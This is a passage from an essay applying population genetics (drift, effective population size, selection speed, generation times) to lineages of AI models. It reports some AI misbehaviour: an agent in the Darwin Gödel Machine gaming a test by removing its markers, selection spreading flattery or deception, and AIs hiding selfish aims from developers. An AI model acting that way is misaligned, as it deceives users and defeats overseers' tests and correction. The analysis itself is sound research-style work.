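Suppose that 1,000 out of a million models leave 1,000 offspring each and the rest leave none. The average number of offspring is 1, the average of the squares is 1,000, and the variance is 1,000 − 1 = 999. The effective population size is therefore about 1,000. Deffner and colleagues derive a matching result for learning. If only *R* randomly chosen individuals can be role models for the next generation, *N*ₑ equals *R*, regardless of population size.

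*N*ₑ can also be estimated without counting the childless models, because the chance that two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent is about 1 in *N*ₑ. Among the 191,072 fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues recorded on Hugging Face, the average fine-tune had about 1,250 siblings, so this chance was about 0.65%. The effective number of parents was therefore about 150, on a site that held 1.86 million models. This figure is rough because the fine-tunes date from several years, not one generation.

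Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, does a similar calculation for each month's fine-tunes of vision-language models, which handle both images and text. In a list of 15 leading parents, donut-base accounts for 28.2% of the fine-tunes. The listed shares add up to 100%, so the 28.2% is probably a share of these parents' fine-tunes only. The effective number of parents among the 15 is just under eight.

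### Which differences count as chance

Only variance due to chance belongs in the formula. If the 1,000 successful models had offspring because of the trait under study, the resulting variance would be due to selection, and including it in the formula would overstate drift. If chance accounted for half the variance, *N*ₑ would be about 2,000 instead of 1,000. The estimate of 150 for Hugging Face is therefore probably too low, since some of those parents were popular because they were good.

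Chance here means anything unrelated to the trait being studied. A famous developer's models may leave many offspring because of the developer's name. An analyst studying answer length should count the resulting variance in offspring number as chance, provided that famous and obscure developers' models give equally long answers.

Epidemiologists also have to separate selection from chance when they study viruses. Yu, Ascensao and colleagues (2024), in *Lineage frequency time series reveal elevated levels of genetic drift*, studied over 490,000 coronavirus genomes from England. They analysed the Alpha and Delta variants separately so that they would not mistake Delta's advantage over Alpha for drift. The effective population size was still 20 to 1,060 times smaller than the number of infected people, a gap too large for known rates of superspreading to explain.

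Measuring drift also requires separating it from errors in the data. Changes due to drift add up over time, while random counting errors don't. Treating errors as drift makes the effective population size look too small. The same could happen with download counts, which sometimes fall when Hugging Face corrects them.

Selection is also less effective when the number of offspring varies widely by chance. In *Heterogeneity in viral populations increases the rate of deleterious mutation accumulation*, Allman, Koelle and Weissman (2022) simulated viruses in cells that produced very different amounts of virus for reasons unrelated to the viruses' genes. Harmful mutations built up faster than when the cells were alike. Similarly, a defect in an AI model can become common if the model happens to be a popular starting point for new ones.

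### How large an advantage has to be

Selection largely determines a variant's fate if its selection coefficient, *s*, is well above 1/*N*ₑ, and drift largely determines it if *s* is well below 1/*N*ₑ. In the population of a million models with an effective size of 1,000, this threshold is 0.1%. Selection will usually prevail if a variant has an advantage of 1% per generation, but will have little influence if the advantage is 0.01%. An analyst who used the full million as the population size would put the threshold at 0.0001% and wrongly conclude that an advantage of 0.01% was decisive.

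If instead ten frontier lineages compete, and their numbers of successors vary about as much as in the Wright–Fisher model, the threshold is 10%. A lineage with an advantage of exactly 10% per generation has roughly a one in five chance of eventually replacing the other nine, compared with one in ten with no advantage. In the larger population, a variant with the same advantage that also started with a tenth of the models would almost certainly take over.

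The threshold is even higher if a few lineages leave most of the successors. If two of the ten lineages leave five successors each and the others leave none, the variance is 4 and *N*ₑ is 2.25, so an advantage would have to be well above 44%. But if every developer replaces its model with exactly one successor, the variance and the opportunity for selection are both zero, so there is no drift or selection among the lineages.

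### Drift in models trained on other models' output

Drift can also occur within a single line of descent. In Gilestro's simplest model, a child's knowledge consists of the item frequencies in *n* samples of its parent's output. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. Diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/*n* each generation. With 200 samples, about 61% of it remains after 100 generations. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a simple word-frequency model that replaces its whole body of text each round, so a rare word that happens not to appear in one round never returns.

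The "population" in this work is the training sample, not the set of models. If a company trains each version of its only model on ten million outputs from the previous version, *n* is ten million and chance removes common behaviours very slowly. But the company has only one lineage, so using ten million as *N*ₑ to judge competition between models would be a serious mistake.

Drift is only a baseline for trained networks, because they don't follow the Wright–Fisher process exactly. Gilestro's sequence generators gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster, going from 30 kinds of handwritten digit to one in 15 generations. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that a small pretrained language model lost more than drift predicts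 in the first copy and less in later ones.

Adding real data in each generation helps preserve diversity, as immigration does in a population. In Gilestro's simplest model, ten real samples per generation preserve about 95% of the original diversity, however many samples come from the parent. The image generator kept all 30 kinds of digit when about 10% of its training data was real. So a behaviour may disappear from a line of distilled models because of a small sample or a lack of real data, even if no one selected against it.

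### Cumulative advantage

A model can also gain users because it is already popular. A developer who can't test hundreds of models may reasonably start with one that has many downloads, so an early lead attracts more users even when it was due to luck.

This process is hard to detect in a real market because the market's history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories by building a music website, Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

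The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

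The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Participants downloaded each song an average of about 17 times in each of the eight worlds, so a few early downloads could make a visible difference. In the second, the site listed the songs in each world by popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent.

In both versions of the experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so sampling error alone did not explain the differences. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

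*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Choosing an AI model differs from choosing a free song because a company can test a model on its own tasks and may lose money if it chooses badly. These differences probably weaken social influence, but Salganik and colleagues expect it to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment because of marketing and media attention.

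### Quality and early arrival in a growing network

Bianconi and Barabási (2001), in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, combine quality and popularity in one formula. In their network model, new nodes, such as web pages, link to existing ones. The probability that a new link goes to node *i* is

Π*ᵢ* = η*ᵢk*ᵢ / Σ η*ⱼk*ⱼ

where *k* is a node's number of links and η is what they call its fitness, meaning its ability to attract links. In the terminology used here, η is only one part of expected fitness, because the expected number of new links also depends on *k*.

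Suppose developers choose base models with probability proportional to the number of derivatives each model already has, multiplied by its fitness, η. An old model with 100 derivatives and an η of 1 has a weight of 100, while a newer one with 10 derivatives and an η of 2 has a weight of 20. The old model therefore gets five of every six new derivatives on average, and counting new derivatives would rank it first. Dividing that count by the number of derivatives each model already has would correctly rank the newer model first, but only if existing derivatives attract new ones in exact proportion to their number.

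If all nodes have the same η, the oldest get the most links. A node that joins when the network has 100 members will on average have ten times as many links as one that joins when it has 10,000. If η varies, a later node with a higher η can overtake older ones, though this may take a long time. For example, if the first node's links grow as *t*^0.4, where *t* is the size of the network, a node with twice the η that joins when *t* is 100 will catch up when *t* reaches 10,000. For some distributions of η, the node with the highest η keeps a fixed share of all links no matter how many nodes join.

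*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT models at first appeared in a large majority of the research papers that used language models, but that their share declined between 2023 and mid-2026. It attributes the early dominance to first-mover advantage. The trend alone doesn't establish that explanation, because GPT models may also have been the best available at the time.

Popularity alone can produce a nonzero selection coefficient. Suppose developers choose between two equally good models with probabilities proportional to each model's current share raised to the power 1.5, a rule that Deffner and colleagues use to model conformity. A model with 60% of the population then gets about 65% of the next generation, and an analyst would calculate a selection coefficient of 0.22 in its favour. If the other model had taken the early lead by chance, the calculation would favour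 it instead.

Fitting a curve to a model's history doesn't separate selection from chance or popularity. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) adapts a formula for scientific citations to predict how many fine-tunes a base model will have. One of the formula's parameters, λ, is called "relative fitness". In this version, the predicted total eventually approaches e^λ − 1, so a λ of 3 means about 19 fine-tunes and a λ of 5 about 147. Because λ is the predicted final count on a logarithmic scale, using it to explain that count would be circular. It may still be useful for forecasting.

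### Testing against a neutral model

A neutral model predicts how frequencies would change through drift alone. If the observed changes are too consistent to fit that prediction, the analyst can reject the model. The best-known application outside biology is to English grammar. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evolutionary forces in language change* that linguists had largely assumed that selection caused any substantial change in the frequency of competing forms.

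In the published study, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, examined 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They used the frequency increment test, which takes the change in a form's share between successive measurements and divides it by

√(2*v*(1 − *v*)Δ*t*)

where *v* is the earlier share and Δ*t* is the time between measurements. The division is needed because drift causes larger changes over longer intervals and when the two forms are about equally common. Under drift, the rescaled changes should average zero, and a *t*-test checks whether they do.

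The test rejected drift for only six of the 36 verbs, and about 30% of such rejections are probably false. Newberry and colleagues also estimated *s* multiplied by the population size, which should be well above 1 for selection to outweigh drift. It was about 30.5 for "lit" replacing "lighted" but only 1.7 for "knit" replacing "knitted". They showed that drift can produce a smooth S-shaped curve when researchers group the data into a few long periods. The S-shaped growth of families on Hugging Face is therefore not, by itself, evidence of selection.

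With few measurements, the test can miss even a large change. For example, the four monthly figures given earlier for open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rise from 11% in April 2026 to 56% in August. The rescaled changes are 0.29, 0.11 and 0.29, which give a *p*-value of about 0.06, so the test does not reject drift at the usual 5% level. If October's share was 70%, adding it would lower the *p*-value to about 0.02, and the test would reject drift.

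*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of dividing the texts into periods. Most divisions again indicated selection for about five verbs, but not always the same ones, and only four verbs tested positive under most divisions. The test is also weak when selection is very strong, because the change may be over after one or two measurements. If a model family goes from 5% to 95% of use between two surveys, the surveys provide only one change to analyse.

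Different methods can also give different results for the same change. Newberry and colleagues found that drift could explain the shifts from "burnt" to "burned" and from "spilt" to "spilled". *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) used another method and found strong evidence against drift for both verbs, with a *p*-value of 0.004 for "burn" and one that rounds to zero for "spill". Failing to reject drift therefore doesn't show that selection was absent.

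Rejecting drift does not show what caused a change. A steady rise in the use of open-weight models could be due to their quality, a series of price cuts, or conformity.

### Rival explanations for a model's success

Many things besides a model's own behaviour and abilities affect how widely people use it.

| Explanation | How it raises a model's count | A comparison that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Developers try a famous company's release first | Models from the same company |
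| Default placement | A product or program calls the model automatically | Users who actively chose a model |
| Price | The developer offers the model free or below cost | Use before and after a price change |
| Licence | Companies may sell products built on the model | The same weights before and after a change of licence |
| Export rules | Rivals are unavailable in some countries | Countries with and without the restriction |

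Several of these have already appeared in the data, such as the default settings in ChatGPT. Bhandari and colleagues found that adoption patterns differed between companies' models, and concluded that a model's success depends on company strategy as well as on the model's intrinsic qualities.

Whether price is a rival explanation depends on why the price is low. A model may be cheap because it needs little computing power, which is a property of the model that its derivatives may inherit. An investor may instead be covering the losses, and the price advantage can then end when the funding stops.

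Even a strong association may have several explanations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 from Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Good documentation may attract users, but well-funded developers may also produce both better models and better documentation, and developers may improve a description after a model becomes popular. The data were collected on a single day, so they can't separate these possibilities.

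### Isolating a model's own properties

As with single traits, the strongest evidence comes from assigning customers to models at random. A company that runs a gateway could do this with two rival developers' models if it hid their names and charged the same price for both. Brand, placement and price could not then explain a difference in how many customers stayed. The company would need about 10,000 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between retention rates of 50% and 52%.

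Such a trial, like the independent group in Music Lab, measures what people do when they can't see others' choices. It can't show how far popularity would magnify a small difference in quality. To measure that, the company would have to divide customers into several separate groups, show each group only its own usage figures, and compare the results.

The sudden withdrawal of a model is a natural experiment because it forces users to reconsider a choice they may have made out of habit. Suppose a model is unavailable for three weeks and 60% of its customers return, while a similar model that stayed available keeps 90% over the same period. The 30-percentage-point difference suggests how much of the first model's use depended on habit and the effort of switching. This comparison requires tracking individual customers rather than total traffic, because new customers can replace the old ones,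 as they did when Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway.

A model's withdrawal is close to random if it was caused by a technical fault that affects models regardless of their quality. An export restriction, however, may apply to a model because it is unusually capable, and publicity about the restriction may attract new customers when the model returns.

When neither randomisation nor a suitable withdrawal is available, an analyst can look for matched releases, which are models that one developer released at the same time, with the same licence, price and publicity, but that differ in the trait of interest. Suppose one of two such models has 300 derivatives after a year and the other has 200. If 500 developers chose independently, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If they chose in groups of ten, with each group following one person's recommendation, there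 were only 50 independent choices, split 30 to 20, and a gap of that size would not be unusual.

It is therefore safer to treat each pair as one observation and collect many pairs. If the version with the trait had more derivatives in 15 of 20 pairs from unrelated developers, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Popularity could still exaggerate the gap within each pair, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the same trait every time.

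## Generation times and whether selection has time to matter

A trait with a proven advantage still takes generations to spread. If a population of AI models passes through only a few generations before the technology changes, selection may have little effect on which traits become common, even if the selection coefficient is well measured.

### Measuring generation time

Generation time is the average age of parents when their offspring appear. To measure it, an analyst subtracts each parent's release date from its offspring's and averages the differences. If a base model gains derivatives when it is one, two, three and ten months old, the generation time is four months. An analyst who stops counting at six months finds only the first three derivatives and gets two months. Including recent parents makes the estimate too short in the same way, because their later offspring don't exist yet.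 Using only parents old enough to have stopped reproducing avoids this error, but the result describes an earlier period.

For frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, release dates are public but parentage usually isn't. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 97 and 29 days apart. If it made each model from the one before, two generations passed, with an average generation time of 63 days. If it made both later models from GPT-5, only one generation passed, and the average generation time was about 112 days, because GPT-5 was 97 days old at the first release and 126 at the second. If it trained all three from an unreleased base model, they are siblings, and we can't work out the generation time from the dates.

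A generation requires one model to inherit something from another, so a release is a different event. Releases can be frequent. Three successive versions of DeepSeek's Flash model led gateway rankings between July and November 2026. Lo and Zhao list both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the tools they used to prepare their paper on coexistence, dated 18 November 2026. Neither sequence shows how many times a developer built one model from another.

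Public fine-tunes are easier to date because Hugging Face records both parent tags and creation dates. IBM released Granite 3.1 in December 2024, and its family had reached five generations when Laufer and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Those four steps took at most about a year, or an average of three months each. This probably understates the typical generation time, because most lines never reach five generations, and a family can only do so within a year if every step is quick.

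Automatically bred agents reproduce much faster. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 created 80 agents in about two weeks, or one every four hours. The generation time was longer, because old agents in the archive can still become parents. If parents were on average 20 rounds old, a generation took three and a half days. In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, which replaced the whole population of neural networks at once, a generation took 17.5 minutes. Spore.fun's agents, which had to raise money before they could reproduce, passed through five generations between December 2024 and May 2025, so each step from one generation to the next took at most about six weeks.

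### Why early offspring count for more

One model leaves ten offspring when it is twelve months old, and another leaves four when it is four months old. The first has the higher absolute fitness. But if all their offspring reproduce on the same schedule, the second model's line has 64 members in the newest generation after a year and the first model's has ten. The monthly growth rate is

*r* = ln(*R*)/*T*

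where *R* is the number of offspring and *T* is the generation time in months. It is 0.19 for the first model and 0.35 for the second.

If offspring appear at several ages, *r* is the value that satisfies

Σ *m*(*x*)e^(−*rx*) = 1

where *m*(*x*) is the number of offspring at age *x*. A model that leaves two offspring at two months and two more at six months has the same total and the same average age as the second model above, but its growth rate is 0.43. The early pair start reproducing sooner, which more than makes up for the delay of the other two.

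A selection coefficient per generation is misleading when variants have different generation times. With the second model as the reference, the first has a coefficient of 1.5, although its line is shrinking relative to the second's. Monthly growth rates are a better comparison. Here they differ by 0.155, so the ratio of the second line to the first rises by about 17% a month. In a shrinking population, early reproduction is a disadvantage. If each model leaves half an offspring on average, a line with a generation time of four months declines three times as fast as one with twelve months.

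### How long a better variant takes to spread

The ratio of a variant's share of the population to the share of all other variants grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. For a variant to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/ln(1 + *s*) generations.

| Advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 17.5 minutes each | At two months each | At six months each |
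|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 311 | 4 days | 52 years | 155 years |
| 10% | 96 | 28 hours | 16 years | 48 years |
| Twofold | 13 | 4 hours | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold | 4 | 70 minutes | 8 months | 2 years |

These figures assume a constant advantage and ignore drift, which can eliminate a rare variant however good it is. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) cites the rule that a new mutation's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore fails to take over about 94% of the time.

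A 10% advantage is unlikely to last 16 years in a market where models on one gateway lose half their traffic in six weeks. So only advantages of about twofold or more have time to spread fully among frontier models, while even a small advantage can spread among bred agents within days.

Usage can change much faster than the table suggests, because the number of running copies can grow without a new generation. On Vercel's gateway, the ratio of open-weight to closed tokens rose about tenfold between April and August 2026. At that pace, a group of models would go from 1% to 99% of tokens in 16 months. Newly released models account for some of this rise, but customers can also switch to an existing model within days.

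### Five generations of strong selection

For traits that vary by degree, such as flattery, the breeder's equation estimates how far selection moves the average in one generation. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 10% of candidates become parents, the parents average 1.75 standard deviations above the population mean. With a heritability of 0.4, their offspring average 0.7 standard deviations above it.

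| Share of candidates that become parents | Rise over five generations, heritability 0.4 | Rise over five generations, heritability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.6 standard deviations | 0.4 |
| Top 10% | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Top 1% | 5.3 | 1.3 |

For example, suppose a population of chatbots agrees with false statements 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Choosing the most flattering tenth of each generation as parents would raise the average to 85% in five generations, or ten months at two months per generation. Only about one in 4,500 of the original chatbots would have agreed that often. But a developer could cancel this effect by training seven percentage points of flattery out of each generation. The calculation assumes that variation doesn't run out, although strong selection usually reduces it.

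The best-known experiment on rapid selection in animals began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. The foxes bred once a year, and his team let fewer than a fifth of each generation become parents. According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, 2% of the sixth generation were "elite" foxes, which are very tame and seek out people much as dogs do. By 2017, about 70% of the foxes were elite.

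The elite share was 35% in the twentieth generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the rise from 2% to 35% is a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations in 14 generations, or 0.12 per generation. With a heritability of 0.4, the breeder's equation predicts at least 0.56. The share of animals above a cut-off is a crude measure, but the gap suggests that the larger figures in the table are optimistic.

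Belyaev's foxes came from captive-bred stock, though popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces his 30 males and 100 females to Soviet fur farms, whose stock descended from foxes that Canadian farmers had bred in captivity since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows a Canadian breeder holding one of his foxes. In 24 foxes from the experiment, all the mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, was of Canadian origin.

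Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev's team selected among differences already in the population, which explains why the foxes changed so quickly. They mention a study of dogs in which nervousness changed within three generations, because the founders already had the trait. When Belyaev tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity and he abandoned the project. Several other traits that people attribute to selection for tameness, such as patches of white fur, had already appeared on the Canadian farms. The breeding population was also small, so even large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes could be due to random drift.

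*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* found that both the tame foxes and a second strain bred for aggression still had considerable genetic diversity after more than 40 generations of selection.

Chatbots trained on human writing are more like the farm foxes than the otters, because some of them already flatter or deceive. Selection could therefore make such behaviour common within a few generations, but it could not spread a behaviour that no model shows.

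### The information limit

The proportion of candidates discarded limits how much information selection can add to a design in one generation. If a developer keeps one candidate in 1,000, the share of any particular design can rise at most 1,000-fold. This amounts to about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no questions can single out one candidate among 1,024. Keeping a fraction *f* of the candidates adds at most log₂(1/*f*) bits, so keeping half adds at most one bit.

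A design that depends on 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions has a 2^(−1,000) chance of arising at random. At 10 bits per generation, selection would need at least 100 generations to make it common. Five generations supply at most 50 bits, enough to pick one alternative out of about a thousand trillion. That is still a small amount of design, since even an adapter with a million 16-bit weights occupies 16 million bits.

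Markets usually supply far less than 10 bits, because they seldom reject 999 models out of 1,000. The general formula for the information gained is

Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

where *p* is each model's share before selection and *q* is its share afterwards. For the four chatbots in the earlier example, whose shares went from a quarter each to 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, this gives a quarter of a bit.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to companies. People design a company's complex features, which may take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and bankruptcy then eliminates some companies, which adds only a handful of bits. The reasoning also applies to AI models. Training adjusts billions of weights and engineers choose the architecture, so selection among finished models can explain very little of how those models work.

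Selection can still explain which behaviours become common, and that may be what matters. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes microscopic robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one robot loses the circuit, its descendants multiply without limit, after a single step of selection that created nothing complex. Bits measure how hard a change is to specify, not how much damage it does. The information limit is therefore a good objection to the idea that selection will soon build elaborate new abilities in AI models, but a poor one to the idea that selection will spread deception, which some models can already practise.

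### How many generations are possible

According to Hendrycks, whether selection has time to matter depends on the number of generations, not years. He expects that AIs will eventually change copies of their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

A million generations in 80 years would require one every 42 minutes. Small neural networks can already go faster than that. At the pace of Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, they would go through 2.4 million generations in 80 years. A billion generations would require one every 2.5 seconds, which is enough time to edit an agent's instructions but not to train a large model. Frontier models with a generation time of two months would go through 480 generations.

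Selection also takes time, because variants have to succeed at different rates before the next generation starts, so a thousand edits an hour aren't a thousand generations of selection. An automated test can score a small change in seconds, but if success means keeping customers, a generation lasts at least the weeks that customers take to decide. Very fast evolution would therefore favour whatever scores well on quick tests, which may differ from what succeeds in a market.

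Generations also require turnover. An agent that doubled its numbers every minute would fill ten million computers in 24 minutes, and after that a new copy could start only where an old one had stopped. Yudkowsky makes this point about self-copying nanodevices, hypothetical machines built atom by atom, which might consume all the available material within a few generations and then hardly change. He argues that a substantial part of the population has to repeatedly die and make room for selection to continue, and that competition for limited resources isn't enough. Developers do free computing power by retiring models, so AI populations have some turnover, but once capacity is full, the rate at which old copies stop limits how fast selection can go.

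In an appendix, Hendrycks says that anyone who calls selection negligible would have to show either that it won't happen or that it will be weak because adaptation is slow, there are few different agents and competition is low. This list omits inheritance. Even with many agents, fierce competition and a new generation every hour, the effects of selection would not accumulate if successors didn't resemble their parents.

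### Whether gains accumulate

Yudkowsky doubts that companies evolve, mainly because they don't pass on their traits faithfully enough. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied when the company creates an offshoot. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can never build up more than about four generations' worth of change. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be intact when another gene that depends on it appears. His figure matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, for a gene that starts as one copy in a population of 100,000.

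Poor copying limits how far selection can raise a trait. If selection raises a trait by one unit each generation, and successors keep half of their parents' total gain over the starting level, the trait levels off at one unit above that level. If successors keep 90%, it levels off at nine. The owl preference in Vo and colleagues' distilled models declined by about a tenth per generation, so if other traits faded at the same rate, a line of distilled models could accumulate about nine generations' worth of selection.

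This objection is much weaker for open-weight models than for companies, because copies and fine-tunes inherit the weights almost intact. It is stronger for frontier models that developers train from scratch on new data. The age of the population also matters. In 2007, Yudkowsky estimated that companies had gone through no more than ten generations. Frontier models with a generation time of two months would reach ten generations in 20 months.

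Perfect copying can also stop evolution, because selection cannot act on identical copies. Yudkowsky cites a Foresight Institute proposal to encrypt a nanodevice's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A copying error would then almost always ruin the device instead of producing a slightly different one. Similarly, when a developer checks copies of a closed model against the original file, the copies can vary only through things outside the weights, such as memories and instructions.

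### Borrowed traits and designed leaps

Selection also weakens when competitors copy each other. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian populations, individuals inherit traits only from their parents and change in small steps. AI developers instead borrow improvements from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, so lines of descent mix and natural selection "loses traction".

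Copying between lineages can have a large effect on how they compete. Suppose two lineages start at equal size and one has a trait that gives it a 10% advantage per generation. Without copying, the lineage with the trait would grow from half the population to 99% in about 48 generations. If its rival copies half of the remaining difference each generation, the advantage falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the leading lineage never exceeds about 55% of the population.

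Yet the trait has spread to almost everyone within a few generations, much faster than it would have through selection alone. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that borrowing weakens selection among lineages, but a harmful trait can still spread by being borrowed. If flattery wins customers, developers may imitate it without waiting for flattering models to leave more descendants. What spreads then depends on what developers choose to copy, and the number of descendants no longer measures the trait's success.

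Their point about designed leaps is consistent with the information limit, because most of a new model's design comes from engineers. But a leap can shorten the time selection needs. A variant with a tenfold advantage takes over in four generations, compared with 96 for a variant with a 10% advantage. Boudry and Friederich add that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself in competition with other models. They expect that even self-improving AIs would direct their own evolution, so selection would not necessarily become blind when humans stop designing them.

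They also discuss AIs that hide selfish aims from the people selecting them. They argue that this would count as Darwinian only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers didn't notice and select against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Requiring "many generations" may be too strict, however, because five generations of strong selection could move a trait by several standard deviations if there were enough heritable variation. The requirement that developers fail to correct the trait is harder to meet, since they only have to offset each generation's gain from selection to stop the trait from rising.

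### When the best variant is rare

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection with inherited learning in a single mathematical model. The environment is in one of two states in each generation, and each individual takes one of two actions. Those whose action suits the state leave *m* offspring, and the others leave none. If one state occurs with probability *p*, and members of a lineage take the action that suits it with probability *f*, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

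ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always took the same action would die out the first time the other state occurred. The growth a lineage loses by behaving differently from the optimum is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

In the main example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is best after the change, and the rest have the old one. With selection alone, the better lineage's logarithmic growth is 0.081 higher per generation, an advantage of about 8%. It needs roughly ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations, to make up half the population. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. If no individual had the better behaviour, selection could never produce it, because the model has no mutation.

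Inherited learning removes this dependence on a rare variant. If each generation of the badly adapted lineage closes a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour and passes on the result, the lineage can adapt without being replaced by the other one. An agent that also searches tries random improvements, each of which closes up to half of the gap, and keeps the best one before learning.

| Mechanism | Generations to remove 99% of the lost growth | At two months each |
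|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 24 years |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 | 3.7 years |
| The same, with one random variant per generation | 6.2 | 1 year |
| The same, with ten random variants per generation | 3.9 | 8 months |

Learning closes 10% of the gap each generation, so about 10% of it (0.9²²) remains after 22 generations. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1% of its initial value. As the two lineages become more alike, the better one loses its advantage and selection fades, as it does when rivals borrow traits.

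These results depend on learning and search always moving towards the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao also consider an agent whose evaluator has the wrong target, where more search leads to the wrong behaviour faster. They mention an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

Selection can eventually correct such an error, because it depends on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator's score, but this may take centuries. If the best value of *f* is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the correctly behaving lineage has an advantage of only about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population, or 300 years at two months per generation.

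In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao derive a lower limit on the time selection takes. If the best type starts with a fraction *z* of a rival's numbers and its expected logarithmic growth is higher by *d* per generation, it takes at least ln(1/*z*)/*d* generations on average to match the rival's numbers. For example, a type that starts with a thousandth of its rival's numbers and has an advantage of 0.01 takes at least 690 generations on average.

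One model describes how AI populations change after humans stop penalising self-directed behaviour. In three examples, the median time for the population to come close to its long-run mix of aligned and self-directed behaviour ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. Larger fitness differences change the population faster. If alignment reduces an instance's offspring by 5% and brings no reward, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations.

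Lo and Zhao assume 50 AI generations for each human one. If a human generation is 25 years, an AI generation lasts six months, and 600 to 2,200 AI generations would take 300 to 1,100 years. A generation of Shvartzman and Ram's small networks takes 17.5 minutes, so the same number would take one to four weeks.
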